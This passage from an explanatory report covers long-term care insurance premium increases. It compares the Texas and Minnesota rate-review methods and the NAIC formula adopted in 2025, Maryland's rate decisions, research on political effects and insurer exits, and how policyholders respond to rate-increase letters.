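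Both can be right, because Serbinowski was describing a block near its end, while the insurers were describing one that still had thousands of members. Even seven more payments are few compared with the roughly 25 that an 80-year-old policyholder may already have made. An insurer that waits until policyholders are that old therefore needs a very large increase to make up for earlier payments that were too low.

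### Texas: only the future counts

Texas regulators tried to keep past losses out of the calculation altogether. Their method considers only holders who are still paying. The insurer projects these holders' future claims and premiums twice, once with the assumptions behind the last increase (or the original price, if there has been none) and once with current assumptions. The increase then covers only the change between the two projections. In the example, which has no expenses, that comes to

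(rise in PV of future claims − rise in PV of future premiums) ÷ PV of future premiums on current assumptions.

Under the insurer's old assumptions, future claims after ten years are valued at $20,060 per remaining policyholder, as of that date. With 1 percent lapses, they are valued at $30,300, which is $10,240 more. More policyholders will also keep paying, which raises the value of future premiums by $847, to $5,873. The premium increase is therefore (10,240 − 847) ÷ 5,873, or 160 percent, compared with 218 percent under the make-up method.

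Markham (2023), in *TX LTC Working Group Comments*, explains the method through contract reserves, the money that an insurer must hold for future claims. Under its old assumptions, the insurer in the example should have $15,034 for each remaining policyholder. It has only $11,630, because fewer people left and forfeited their money than it expected. Under the Texas method, the insurer must cover this shortfall of about $3,400 itself. After 15 years, the shortfall is about $10,300 per policyholder.

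Texas also requires the same interest rate in both projections, so a fall in investment returns cannot justify an increase. An insurer that assumed a 6 percent return when it set premiums and earned 4 percent bears that loss itself.

The method has practical weaknesses, and Markham, an actuary at the Texas insurance department, concedes several of them. It needs the original assumptions, which many companies do not have. If a state approved only part of an earlier increase, the next calculation still treats the earlier assumptions as fully paid for, so it leaves out the part the state refused. The calculated increase can also become excessive late in a block's life, because the insurer divides the cost by a small amount of future premium. The multistate team found that the method did not work well on older blocks, especially those with increases that predated the method.

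### Minnesota's method and the formula of December 2025

Minnesota's method lets the insurer recover some past losses, but less as the block of policies shrinks. From 2022 the multistate team calculated increases under both states' methods and used judgment to choose or blend the results. In late 2024 a working group of state actuaries settled on Minnesota's method alone, after nine years of study according to Hilton's *'We could analyze this forever'*. The version the NAIC adopted a year later has three steps.

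The final increase is a weighted average of the make-up increase and the if-knew increase. The weight on the make-up increase is the share of original policyholders who remain, and the if-knew increase gets the rest. If half remain, the two increases count equally. As that share approaches zero, the result approaches the if-knew increase, which contains no charge for past losses.

**Cost-sharing.** The insurer then gives up part of the blended increase, and gives up more of it as the cumulative increase grows:

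| Part of the cumulative blended increase | Holders pay | Insurer bears | Holders' share under the previous formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100% | 95% | 5% | 84% |
| 100% to 400% | 65% | 35% | 57% |
| 400% to 800% | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Above 800% | 15% | 85% | 50% |

**Deducting past increases.** The insurer divides one plus the allowed cumulative increase by one plus the increases already in force, and subtracts one.

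For the $784 policy after ten years, 90.4 percent of the buyers remain. The blended increase is

0.904 × 218% + 0.096 × 73% ≈ 204%,

and cost-sharing reduces it to

0.95 × 100% + 0.65 × 104% ≈ 163%.

There are no past increases to deduct, so the premium rises to $2,058. Blending changes little here because so many people have kept their policies. This is slightly awkward, because the more an insurer underestimated how many people would keep their policies, the more weight the method gives to its past losses.

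The NAIC's illustration is more extreme. The original premium is $1,000, the if-knew premium is $1,500 and the make-up premium is $30,000. Of the original policyholders, 46 percent remain, and they now pay $5,050 after earlier increases totaling 405 percent. The blended increase over the original premium is 1,361 percent, which cost-sharing cuts to 494 percent. After deducting the earlier increases, the insurer may raise the current premium by 18 percent, to about $5,940. Under the pure loss-ratio method, the remaining policyholders would have to pay $30,000.

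Applied to the $784 policy, the methods give these cumulative increases and new premiums:

| Method | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-knew premium | 73% ($1,356) | 73% ($1,356) | 73% ($1,356) |
| Texas | 111% ($1,651) | 160% ($2,037) | 224% ($2,540) |
| Adopted NAIC method | 106% ($1,616) | 163% ($2,058) | 308% ($3,200) |
| Make-up premium | 120% ($1,720) | 218% ($2,491) | 524% ($4,893) |

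Under the adopted method, the insurer bears about 11 percent of the original shortfall if it acts after five years, 25 percent after ten and 41 percent after 15. Andersen describes the higher burden on companies that wait as a feature of the formula. It gives insurers a reason to admit a mistake early, although a company that waits still collects more from each remaining policyholder than one that acts sooner.

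Texas and Minnesota disagree sharply about principle, but their methods give similar results for much of a policy's life. In a written response to the choice of Minnesota's method, Texas said it had compared its method with a modified version of Minnesota's on more than 30 filings. The Texas result usually fell between the Minnesota figures with and without cost-sharing.

The two states disagreed mainly over the discount rate. Texas objected that Minnesota's calculation used the low interest rate that states prescribe for reserves, and so could show losses that had never happened. In the example, the $784 premium would have been right if lapses had run at exactly 5 percent and the fund had earned exactly 6 percent. Even then, a discount rate of 4 percent would have made the required premium appear to be $1,016, and the insurer could have claimed a 30 percent increase on the day it sold the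 policy.

The adopted text largely deals with this objection. It values the original projection at the return the insurer assumed when it set the price. It values the current projection at average corporate bond yields minus 0.25 percentage points for defaults, with the rate moving over five years to a target of 4 percent. Because the yields come from a public index, an insurer that lost money on risky investments cannot pass that loss to policyholders. However, a general fall in interest rates counts toward an increase, unlike in Texas.

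### Did the new formula really charge insurers more?

Regulators revised the cost-sharing percentages in 2025 because they were worried about people over 85 who had held their policies for more than 25 years and had already faced increases above 400 percent. Some feared that a rule based on age would invite legal challenges, so regulators used the size of the cumulative increase, which tended to be largest for the oldest policyholders. According to the NAIC's minutes, the change raised the insurer's share from 50 to 85 percent for high increases.

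The new formula is better for policyholders only when the increase is very large. NAIC's *Health Actuarial (B) Task Force* (2025) includes a memo from the firm Risk & Regulatory Consulting, which found that the previous formula was better for policyholders whenever the blended increase was between 30 and 642 percent. The percentages in the two formulas confirm this. In the ten-year example, the old formula would have allowed an increase of 144 percent, and the new one allows 163 percent. After 15 years, the figures are 272 and 308 percent. In the NAIC's own illustration, where the increases are larger, the old formula would have allowed a cumulative increase of 722 percent, and the new one allows 494 percent.

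The firm noted that cumulative increases above 500 percent were uncommon and concluded that the change appeared to benefit companies significantly. Regulators may still have had a sensible reason to be more lenient on moderate increases, because early increases prevent larger ones later. Missouri proposed no cost-sharing on the first 100 percent. Colorado replied that this would not "appropriately penalize underpriced products", and most of the working group preferred the version with a 5 percent reduction.

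### Safeguards against excessive increases

The size of the increase depends as much on the target loss ratio as on the forecast. If an insurer keeps 40 percent of every premium for expenses and profit, it needs $1,417 of new premium to pay $850 of extra claims. But much of that 40 percent originally paid for commissions and other sales costs, which don't recur when the insurer raises the price. Most states have therefore adopted rules for newer policies that require claims to equal at least 58 percent of the initial premium and 85 percent of any increase. Under the 85 percent requirement, the insurer can charge only $1,000 of new premium for the same $850 of claims. For older policies, Texas uses 60 and 80 percent.

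This split can limit an increase more than cost-sharing does. Suppose the insurer in the example had priced in expenses and profit, so that it expected to pay 58 percent of premiums in claims. After ten years, the 58/85 test would reduce the make-up increase from 218 to 149 percent. That is less than the 163 percent from the blended method, and the NAIC text requires the team to recommend the lower figure. After 15 years, the test would allow 358 percent, so the blended method's lower figure of 308 percent would apply.

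Another safeguard applies to insurers that priced too low to win customers. If an insurer's original assumptions about lapses, deaths or investment returns were out of line with the industry average at the time, the team measures the increase from a higher "benchmark premium". If competitors had assumed 3 percent lapses when this insurer assumed 5 percent, the benchmark would be $1,040 instead of $784. The adjustment fades evenly over 20 years from the sale, so after ten years the team would start from $912, and the if-knew increase would be 49 percent instead of 73 percent.

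The NAIC phases out the adjustment because it assumes that no insurer would plan on 20 years of losses. But the safeguard does little for the policies that caused most of the problems. Policies sold before December 2005 had already passed the 20-year mark when the NAIC adopted the method. Comparing an insurer with the industry average also identifies only outliers, and in the 1990s most of the industry made the same mistake about lapses.

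The team must also decide how much to trust limited data on claims at very old ages. Suppose an insurer expected claims of $60,000 from each holder who reaches 90, but its first few dozen cases average $80,000. Holders may face a much larger increase later if regulators ignore the new data until they are certain, but will have paid too much if regulators accept it in full and the early cases prove unusual. Under the NAIC method, the team gives the new data partial weight. With a weight of one half, it would use $70,000. The insurer can ask for the rest if later claims support it, but it cannot file again with the team merely because it wanted more.

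The text does not specify the weight. Andersen says the team applies judgment most often in setting it, partly because some companies give their own uncertain forecasts "full credit".

### The dispute over past losses

Nearly everyone involved agrees that remaining policyholders shouldn't pay for all past losses, and Andersen says that almost no company asks for the full make-up increase. But they disagree on what counts as recovering a past loss. The *LTC Rate Increase Survey Webinar* (2021) found that insurers used three tests: the if-knew premium (the most restrictive), the Minnesota method and the Texas method. On the $784 policy after ten years, an insurer could request an increase of either 73 percent or 160 percent and, in both cases, say that it was not recovering past losses.

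Insurers object most strongly to the explicit cost-sharing. In July 2025 two trade groups, the American Council of Life Insurers and AHIP, wrote to NAIC that the cost-sharing was "not backed by actuarial principles" and amounted to a cap on increases. They warned that earlier efforts to cap increases had contributed to a major insolvency in which thousands of policyholders lost coverage. The chair of the American Academy of Actuaries' long-term care committee had similarly argued, in InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators take heat from all corners on new LTC rate review proposal*, that changes made solely to reduce increases for certain policyholders could not be called purely actuarial.

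That description is accurate, because no calculation of claims or interest produces a 35 percent reduction between 100 and 400 percent. Regulators chose the figure by comparing proposals and voting. But the make-up premium is not purely actuarial either. Restoring the original loss ratio assigns the whole loss to policyholders, and an actuary can calculate the size of a loss but not who should bear it. Texas regulators asked "Where is the transfer of risk?" about increases above 500 percent.

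Regulators justify cost-sharing by what buyers knew. State laws generally require rates to be fair, reasonable and not misleading. Companies could not show Andersen's department that they had warned buyers of very large increases, and Andersen described cost-sharing to Bohn as a balanced response to what could otherwise have seemed misleading. Insurers can fairly reply that they disclosed their right to raise premiums, and Genworth tells its customers that the provision is on the first page of the policy. But a buyer who reads that a premium may change still doesn't know that it may triple. This argument justifies making the insurer pay a larger share of large increases than of small ones, though it does not determine the exact percentages.

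Regulators may relax the cost-sharing when an insurer's survival depends on the increase, which also partly answers the solvency objection. But customers of the weakest companies may then get the least protection.

The trade groups' best argument concerns delays that regulators caused. In a May 2025 letter, they asked the NAIC not to apply cost-sharing to the part of an increase that exists only because a state had delayed, reduced or refused an earlier request. Suppose the insurer in the example asks for an increase after ten years and a state refuses until year 15. The insurer's share of the shortfall rises from 25 to 41 percent, just as it would if the insurer had waited until year 15 to ask. The extra 16 percentage points have nothing to do with what buyers were told at the sale, and the adopted formula does not adjust for them.

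## What regulators approved and how limits on increases changed the market

An insurer with the right to raise premiums can raise them only as much as regulators approve, and regulators decide long after the insurer has set its original price. In an earlier example, an insurer underestimated lifetime claims by $14,000 a policy. If it requests an increase that would cover the full shortfall and regulators approve three-quarters of it, the insurer recovers $10,500. If they approve 15 percent, it recovers $2,100 and loses almost as much on the guaranteed renewable policy as it would have on a noncancelable one.

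Aizawa and Ko collected requests for premium increases from 2007 to 2017 by long-term care insurers that had done business in California, covering every state where those insurers operated. Regulators approved some increase for about 89 percent of the requests. Insurers asked for an average increase of about 40 percent and received a little over half of that.

### Maryland and Continental Casualty

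On January 13, 2026, Maryland approved a 32.25 percent premium increase, spread over two years, on Continental Casualty policies with lifetime benefits and no inflation protection. The company had asked for 212.3 percent, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Long-Term Care Approved Rates for 2026* (2026). On similar policies with limited benefit periods, it asked for 79.1 percent and received 21 percent. A policyholder in the first group paying $2,000 a year would have paid $6,246 under the company's request, and will pay $2,645 after the second approved increase.

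The 32.25 percent is two compounded 15 percent increases (1.15 × 1.15 = 1.3225). Under the Code of Maryland Regulations' *Policy Practices and Provisions*, a renewal premium may not exceed any premium the insurer charged for the policy in the previous 12 months by more than 15 percent. The commissioner may allow more if policyholders are using their benefits far more than expected. The exception doesn't mention lapses or investment returns, so an insurer whose main error was overestimating lapses would apparently have to stay within the cap.

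Other recent decisions appear in the agency's *Long-Term Care Approved Rates for 2025* (2025) and *Long-Term Care Approved Rates for 2024* (2024):

| Insurer and policies | Decision | Requested | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Life, form S-6000 | March 2025 | 611% | 52.1% over three years |
| Lincoln Benefit Life, form LB-6301 | November 2025 | 382% | 15% |
| Continental Casualty, lifetime benefits with automatic increases | December 2024 | 263.3% | 52.1% over three years |
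| Continental Casualty, lifetime benefits without inflation protection | January 2026 | 212.3% | 32.25% over two years |
| Allianz, form 10-P-Q-MD, lifetime benefits | December 2024 | 38% | 38% over three years |
| Metropolitan Life, three group forms | July 2025 | 24.04% at once | 24% over two years |
| Bankers Life, four forms | March 2025 | 20% | None |

No filing in these lists received an increase of more than 52.1 percent, which equals three increases of 15 percent, compounded. At 15 percent a year, Continental Casualty would need nine annual increases to reach the premium it requested in January 2026.

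When a state approves a smaller increase than an insurer requested, the insurer can ask for the rest later. In March 2024, John Hancock requested up to 60.2 percent on one policy form and received 15 percent. In May 2025, it requested an average of 35 percent on the same form and again received 15 percent. The cap spared customers a sudden large increase, but they faced a series of smaller ones with no announced end.

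The cap alone does not explain the decisions, since Lincoln Benefit Life received one step and State Life received three. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Long Term Care Insurance Rate Review Process in Maryland* describes an actuary's review, a second review by colleagues, a public hearing and a final decision by the commissioner. The published notices seldom give reasons, but when regulators refused Bankers Life, they told the company that its lifetime loss ratio was close to the original target, "with a decent profit margin", and that its projections were still uncertain.

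The difference between the rate increase an insurer requests and the one regulators approve is also an unreliable measure of what the insurer lost. Insurers know about the cap, and one that expects a reduction has a reason to request more than it needs.

### When states disagree

Other states restrict increases in other ways. Connecticut refused Brighthouse's request for a 97.5 percent increase. In July 2025 the Maine Bureau of Insurance (2025) reduced many of the increases Genworth requested, but acknowledged that some policyholders would still face steep increases.

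California takes a long time to decide on long-term care insurance rate filings. *LTC Insurance the Golden State's Silver Bottleneck*, an analysis by ICLE, a law and economics think tank, examined 43 California filings submitted between 2020 and 2025. Rate filings took 905 days on average, compared with fewer than 85 days for comparable filings elsewhere. The sample is small, but a delay of two and a half years leaves fewer future premiums to cover a shortfall.

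People with the same policy from the same company can pay very different premiums, depending on what increases their state approves. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policyholders in each of two states, all paying $2,000 a year, and it needs another $1,000 a year from each. If the first state approves the full increase and the second allows only 15 percent, or $300, the insurer is left $700,000 a year short in the second state.

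The insurer may try to recover that money in the first state by raising each policyholder's premium by $1,700 instead of $1,000. It could justify this with a nationwide loss ratio based on the premiums it actually collected, because the second state's low premiums would make the whole block look worse. Regulators can prevent this by recalculating the ratio as though every state had approved the same increases. Even then, policyholders in the first state pay $3,000 and those in the second pay $2,300 for the same benefits. The first group therefore contributes more to keeping the company solvent, though both depend on it to pay their claims.

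Some regulators have themselves complained that states that are too tough on insurers may lead them to impose larger increases in other states, according to ThinkAdvisor's *State Regulators Post LTC Insurance Rate Review Draft* (2021).

The best evidence that insurers shift costs between states comes from home insurance. *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance* (Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva, 2022) found that after losses, insurers raised rates less often and by smaller amounts in strictly regulated states, and made up for it by raising rates in less regulated ones. Home insurers can reprice every year and keep finding new customers, so they have more room to do this than an insurer with an old block of long-term care policies. Unequal premiums across states are well documented in long-term care insurance, but deliberate cost shifting is only plausible.

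The multistate review described in the previous section was meant to reduce these differences. S&P Global (2023) reported in December that the review had helped but was not the complete fix insurers wanted. Maryland's decisions since then show that each state still has considerable freedom.

### How elections affect approvals

Twelve states elect their insurance commissioners, and governors appoint most of the others. *The Effect of Political Frictions on the Pricing and Supply of Insurance* (Liu and Liu, 2024) tests whether politics affects commissioners' decisions.

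Liu and Liu found that regulators were 13 percent more likely to approve a request for an increase after an election year, and that they granted 4 percent more of the amount requested. Insurers often file for an increase on one policy in many states at once, when some of those states have just held an election and others are approaching one. Liu and Liu compared the decisions that the same insurer received for the same policy at the same time, so the result can't be explained by, for example, weaker companies happening to file before elections.

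If regulators would otherwise approve 70 of 100 requests, a 13 percent rise means about 79 approvals. The effect on the size of the increase is much smaller, at most two percentage points on a request for 50 percent. Elections therefore explain little of the gap between what Continental Casualty wanted and what it got. They are useful to the study because their timing is unrelated to how many policyholders lapse or need care. If approvals follow the electoral calendar at all, something other than actuarial evidence is affecting them.

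Liu and Liu also found that Republican regulators approved increases more often than Democratic regulators did, and approved larger ones. Companies under Democratic regulators had 60 percent of the cash flows of companies under Republican regulators. This comparison is less convincing than the one based on elections, because states that tend to have Democratic regulators may differ from other states in their care costs or in the policies people bought.

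When regulators approved less than insurers requested, insurers had persistently lower cash reserves and were more likely to leave the market. An insurer that received one standard deviation less of its requested increase was 20 percent more likely to leave the next year. For example, a 5 percent chance of leaving would rise to 6 percent. Regulators' decisions may not fully explain even this modest link, because an insurer with a badly underpriced block of policies will probably request a very large increase, receive a small part of it, and have good reasons to leave anyway.

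Liu and Liu provide more direct evidence that refusals can drive insurers away. They quote a 2018 filing in which Genworth said it had suspended sales in Hawaii, Massachusetts, New Hampshire and Vermont, and would consider doing the same in other states where it could not get satisfactory increases. A company has an interest in making such threats, but Genworth had already suspended sales in four states.

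Liu and Liu suggest handing these decisions to a rotating national committee of regulators. The multistate team is a step in that direction, but it can only advise.

### The rate stability rules of 2000

State caps and refusals mostly affect policies that insurers have already sold. In 2000, the NAIC tried to keep insurers from underpricing new policies by revising its model regulation, a template that states may adopt. The earlier version relied on the 60 percent test, which did not prevent underpricing.

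The new rules dropped that test for initial premiums. Instead, an actuary must certify that the premium will cover expected costs for the life of the policy without any increase, even under "moderately adverse conditions". If the insurer raises premiums anyway, the 85 percent test applies to the added revenue, and the insurer must report its premiums and claims to the state for at least three years. The certification encourages insurers to charge enough at the start, and the 85 percent test makes it less profitable to underprice a policy and raise premiums later.

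Between 2001 and 2012, 41 states adopted the rules, more in 2003 than in any other year. The rules cover only policies issued after a state adopted them, so they did not help people who had bought coverage in the 1990s.

Premiums on the newer policies were steadier. The average cumulative increase since 2001 was 31 percent on policies under the rules and 55 percent on others, according to an insurance agency's figures in InvestmentNews' *States try to beat back rate increases on long-term-care policies*. But the newer policies also had less time to accumulate increases. Aizawa and Ko avoid this problem by comparing policies of the same age. At a given age, about 10 percent of the plans sold under the rules had an increase, compared with 15 percent of earlier ones. For the newer plans, regulators also approved a smaller share of what insurers requested, about 55 percent compared with 75 percent.

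The rules may be only part of the reason later policies had smaller increases. Insurers were already correcting their lapse assumptions when the rules were introduced, so those policies would probably have needed smaller increases anyway. Lower claims don't seem to explain the difference, since plans sold under the rules had claims about 9 percent higher roughly ten years after sale.

It is also unclear whether insurers priced more carefully at the start. Aizawa and Ko found no significant change in initial premiums overall. When they looked only at brand-new plans and excluded the most extreme prices, initial premiums rose by $330, or 17 percent, as one would expect from the certification.

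Aizawa and Ko measured the effect on supply by following 24 states that introduced the rules at different times between 2002 and 2005, tracking each from two years before adoption to two years after. By the end, the average state had lost about ten plans and two insurers. Nearly all the insurers that left were small, with less than 5 percent of the state's sales. The number of small insurers fell by 6.6 percent, while the rules had no significant effect on whether large insurers stayed.

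### Weighing steadier premiums against fewer sellers

Buyers benefit from steadier premiums but lose some choice. To compare the two effects, Aizawa and Ko built a model with three stages. First, small insurers decide whether to enter a state's market. Second, insurers set their initial premiums, and consumers decide whether to buy and from whom. Third, insurers learn the actual interest rates, nursing home prices and claims, and may raise premiums on existing customers, who can no longer switch. Based on survey evidence, Aizawa and Ko assume that 42 percent of buyers mistakenly expect their premium to stay constant.

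Raising the premium costs the insurer

c₀ + (c₁ ÷ 2) × (new premium − old premium)².

The fixed cost c₀ covers preparing and filing a request. The second term covers regulatory resistance and damage to the insurer's reputation. It depends on the square of the increase, so doubling the increase quadruples this term. In the basic version of the model, almost nobody leaves because of a higher premium, so the insurer raises it until any further increase would add more cost than revenue. Doubling c₁ then halves the increase. Aizawa and Ko estimate that adopting the rules of 2000 raised c₀ by 24 percent and nearly tripled c₁.

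They then used the model to simulate looser and stricter rules. Under looser rules, with c₁ at half its estimated value, premiums after repricing were about 12 percent higher, and there were over 6 percent more small insurers. Under stricter rules, with c₁ doubled, premiums after repricing were about 7 percent lower, but consumer welfare rose by only 0.05 percent. That gain is equivalent to being able to spend 0.05 percent more, or $20 a year for someone who spends $40,000.

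The figure appears to be an average across everyone who might buy, and only about a fifth of them do. Even if all the gain went to actual buyers, each would gain only about $100 a year.

Aizawa and Ko also simulated a complete ban on increases, which would make every policy noncancelable. Later premiums fell by 15 percent, initial premiums rose by about 2 percent, and 5 percent of the small insurers left the market. Large insurers' profits fell by almost 8 percent, while consumers gained 0.10 percent.

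In the model, stricter rules help consumers very little because the harm from losing insurers nearly cancels the benefit of steadier premiums. The size of that harm depends heavily on how the model values choice. In the model, each buyer has a personal taste for each company, so every additional insurer gives buyers another chance of finding one they like. This is a common way to model demand, but it may exaggerate what people lose when a state has 24 small insurers instead of 26. The model also treats small insurers as identical, and none of them goes bankrupt. Some of the real insurers that left may have been the ones least able to keep their promises, and buyers were arguably better off without them.

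The model also shortens a policy's life. Its consumers buy at 65 and pay the initial premium for eight years, then the revised one for four. An actual buyer may hold a policy for 30 years and face several increases after age 80. The model omits the option of accepting lower benefits to avoid an increase. Steadier premiums may therefore be worth more to actual policyholders than to those in the model.

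Other simplifications have the opposite effect. Consumers in the model cannot save, and savings would help them absorb a premium increase, so Aizawa and Ko treat their estimate of the benefit as an upper bound. They also argue that including insurer bankruptcies would strengthen the case against strict limits, because an insurer that cannot raise premiums is more likely to fail.

The model predicts that the rules of 2000 reduced the number of small insurers by 5.7 percent, close to the 6.6 percent observed. Aizawa and Ko chose one of the model's parameters to match the observed effect, so this agreement supports the model less than an independent prediction would.

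The paper concludes that current regulation is too strict. That follows only if insurers' profits count alongside consumers' welfare, because consumers were slightly better off under every simulated tightening, including a complete ban on increases.

### From more than 100 sellers to about a dozen

More than 100 insurers sold long-term care policies in 2000, and fewer than a dozen sell stand-alone policies now, according to Forte. Aizawa and Ko found that the number of insurers making new sales peaked in 2002 and began to fall sharply in 2003, the year the most states adopted the new rules.

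Despite the striking coincidence, the measured effect is far too small to explain the collapse. A loss of two insurers per state within two years is a small part of a nationwide decline of almost 90 percent. The estimate could be too low, however, because it compares states that had adopted the rules with states that had not yet. If an insurer responded to the spread of the rules by leaving every state at once, its exit would look like a result of nationwide conditions rather than of the rules.

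For ASPE's *Exiting the Market* (2013), the federal health department surveyed executives from companies that had left the market. Aizawa and Ko report that over 60 percent of the executives cited worries about getting rate increases if they needed them. But the executives could give several reasons, and it is easier to blame regulators than one's own forecasts.

Several large insurers left the market well after most states had adopted the rules. Allianz stopped selling in 2009 and MetLife in late 2010. InvestmentNews' *Long-term-care insurance may go way of the dinosaur* lists longer lives, underpriced existing policies and low bond returns as pressures on the industry at that time. *Prudential Latest Insurer to Exit Individual LTC* (Lysiak, 2012) reports that Prudential cited low interest rates and uncertainty about future rates when it stopped selling individual policies in 2012. Forte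 attributes part of the industry's retreat to a broader change in how life insurers approach risk.

These causes are hard to separate because each makes the others worse. An insurer that has just discovered large losses on its old policies will be reluctant to sell new ones, especially if regulators are refusing the increases that would reduce those losses. Limits on increases probably hastened the collapse and drove out some small sellers. But the market would have shrunk a great deal even without the limits, because the policies had been too cheap and far fewer people want them at a price that covers their cost.

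### The case for limits

The number of sellers matters mainly to people who haven't yet bought a policy. When Prudential stopped selling, it promised to honor its existing contracts, as guaranteed renewable terms require. An 82-year-old policyholder gains little from a wider choice of insurers, since almost none would accept a new customer of that age.

Competition therefore does not restrain the price of an existing policy. The holder can pay the increase, accept less cover, or forfeit decades of premiums. The courts have helped little. InsuranceNewsNet's column *Premiums rise for care policies* reports that policyholders have brought many class actions, but the columnist knows of none that forced an insurer to keep the same cover at its initial price. That leaves the state regulator as the main protection against an insurer that raises premiums simply because its customers cannot leave.

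*Disparities in Long-Term Care Insurance Access* (Killelea, 2026), a report for the consumer representatives to the NAIC, presents the consumers' side. Some policyholders have seen their premiums more than double in a single year. One told an interviewer that increases had roughly followed the cost of living for about 17 years before a sudden, large one. Many were offered lower benefits instead of an increase, which Killelea describes as a perceived "bait and switch".

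The case for limiting premium increases is strong. The insurer made the forecast, wrote the contract and had far more information than the buyer, and limits make it bear part of the cost of an optimistic price. They also give policyholders time to adjust, since a retired couple can plan more easily for premiums that rise 15 percent a year than for premiums that triple at once.

The most serious objection to limits on premium increases is that they could leave insurers unable to pay claims. Liu and Liu's finding about cash reserves is more troubling than their finding about exits because it affects the people the limits are supposed to protect. Policyholders gain little from a low premium if their insurer later runs out of money.

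Killelea doesn't expect better regulation of private policies to solve the problem. Only 3 percent of Americans aged 50 and older have this insurance, and the report favors public programs like the one in Washington State. Workers there pay 0.58 percent of their wages and can receive up to $36,500 toward care in 2026.

The timing of a limit matters as much as its strictness. An insurer that knows the limit before it sells a policy can charge more from the start or decide not to sell, and buyers can see the price before they commit. The rules of 2000 worked this way. When a regulator refuses an increase 25 years after the sale, the insurer can no longer change the original price, and neither the insurer nor its customers could have known at the time of sale what the regulator would decide.

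## What the increases did to policyholders and insurers

About 5.8 million people still held stand-alone long-term care policies at the end of 2024, according to Milliman. When an increase is approved, the insurer sends them a letter with the new premium and some ways to avoid the increase. Many have had several increases. *Long-term care rate increase survey* (Bergerson, Duxbury and Williamson, 2025) covers 37 recent nationwide requests for increases from insurers that together receive over 75 percent of the industry's premiums. In more than a fifth of the responses, the insurer was making at least its sixth request.

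### The choices in the letter

Policyholders facing an increase can pay the new premium and keep their cover, or they can take a reduced benefit option and accept less cover to avoid some or all of the increase. If they stop paying, some keep a small paid-up benefit and the rest lose all cover.

Insurers offered a lower daily benefit in all of the recent requests, a shorter benefit period in 92 percent, a longer wait before benefits begin in 89 percent, and the removal of inflation protection in 82 percent. In about a quarter, they offered cash to people who gave up the policy, though only in certain states. Fred Andersen, the Minnesota regulator, told Bohn that most states do not require reduced benefit options but that most insurers have offered them for more than ten years. The American Academy of Actuaries (2022) notes that policyholders can generally cut their benefits at any time.

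These options are hard to compare. For instance, insurers set the new premium in two different ways when a policyholder drops inflation protection. The $150 daily benefit from 1999 had grown to about $560 by 2026. Some insurers let the holder keep the $560 benefit and pay the no-inflation premium for the original $150. Others charge the no-inflation premium for $560, which is about 3.7 times as much.

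Rourke, Cude and colleagues (2025), in *LTCI Rate Increase Letters and Choice*, a research presentation for the NAIC, show a sample table for someone facing an 89.5 percent increase. These are four of its six options:

| Option | Annual premium | Maximum lifetime benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Default | $3,782 (no increase) | $320,000 |
| Larger benefit cut | $3,782 (no increase) | $252,000 |
| Partial increase | $5,673 (+50%) | $321,000 |
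| Full increase | $7,166 (+89.5%) | $376,000 |

On these figures, the partial increase costs $1,891 more a year than the default and adds $1,000 of lifetime cover. The two options presumably differ in some other way, such as how fast the daily benefit grows, but the table doesn't show how.

The paid-up benefit is called contingent nonforfeiture because the holder avoids forfeiting everything but usually qualifies only after a large enough premium increase. It typically equals the premiums paid so far, without interest. In the earlier example, an insurer sold a policy for $784 a year when it should have charged $1,356. A holder who stopped paying after ten years would keep $7,840 of cover, enough for 22 days in a private nursing home room at the median price in Genworth's survey. The insurer would be holding about $11,630 for that person.

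Insurers offered this small benefit to all affected policyholders in only 63 percent of the recent requests, down from 83 percent in a 2021 survey. In 21 percent of the recent requests, they offered it only where a rule or regulator required it.

### Why old policyholders stay

Unlike a car insurance customer, an 80-year-old with a long-term care policy can almost never switch companies when the price rises, partly because a new policy would cost even more. If someone bought the benefits of the $784 policy ten years later than the existing holder did, the fair premium would be about $4,040 a year, because claims would be ten years closer and the buyer would have no fund built up from earlier premiums. The existing holder would pay $2,058 a year even after the increase that the NAIC's method allows.

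New applicants must also pass the insurer's health screening. InsuranceNewsNet writes that insurers deny coverage to nearly half of the applicants who most need it. A policyholder who has developed dementia would almost certainly be unable to buy another policy at any price.

Paying the higher premium is therefore often the least bad choice. At the ten-year point, the holder's ten remaining payments of $2,058 have a present value of about $16,060 at 6 percent interest, while the expected $60,000 claim has a present value of about $33,500. The holder cannot recover the earlier premiums either way. The remaining payments would exceed the value of the expected claim only if the annual premium rose above about $4,290, a 448 percent increase on the original.

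Friedberg, Hou and colleagues (2017) reached a similar result in *Lapses in Long-Term Care Insurance*. They calculated that, for a typical policy bought at 65, the remaining benefits are worth more than the remaining premiums from about age 68 for women and 73 for men.

The calculation changes for people with little money, because Medicaid pays for care once they have used up their savings. In Friedberg and colleagues' model, a policy was worth buying at 65 only for single men from about the 80th percentile of wealth upward and single women from a little above the 70th. An elderly policyholder whose savings have collapsed may reasonably stop paying premiums for care that Medicaid would cover anyway.

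### How many accept the increase

Estimates of how policyholders respond to rate increases differ widely. Bergerson and colleagues averaged what insurers reported about recent requests. Nelson (2017), in *Rate Increase Approaches Impact LTC Policyholder Behavior*, followed a single block of more than 22,000 policyholders through a medium-to-large increase. A press release from the American Association for Long-Term Care Insurance, *Most Consumers Choose To Pay Higher LTCi Premiums* (2022), gives a range for the share who paid in full. Rourke and colleagues asked 1,118 people to imagine receiving a letter about a rate increase.

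| Evidence | Pay in full | Reduce benefits | Take the paid-up benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergerson and colleagues, recent requests | Not given | 11.9% | 2.0% |
| Nelson, one block | Not given | 20.2% | 9.1% |
| American Association for Long-Term Care Insurance | 50–60% | Not given | Not given |
| Rourke and colleagues, imagined choice | 28% | 55% | 16% |

The hypothetical choices are probably the worst guide to what policyholders actually do. Only 12 percent of the respondents had a traditional long-term care policy. They also had to pick an answer, whereas real policyholders who do nothing often keep paying. Rourke and colleagues report the same pattern among respondents who had cover, but none of them was deciding about a real bill.

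Nelson's block had unusually attractive paid-up benefits, which Nelson thinks raised the number of people who took them. The industry survey is more representative. Its averages imply that about 86 percent of policyholders either paid in full or dropped the policy and got nothing, two groups that fared very differently. If 50 to 60 percent paid in full, as the trade association's figure would suggest, at least a quarter of policyholders dropped their policies and got nothing. That seems far too many, given how much most of them would lose, so the association's figure may describe larger increases.

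Some policyholders pay the increase or cut their benefits without understanding the decision. Rourke and colleagues summarize earlier interviews in which 14 financial planners complained that the letters left out some options and created stress and a false sense of urgency. Clients could follow the wording without understanding the consequences.

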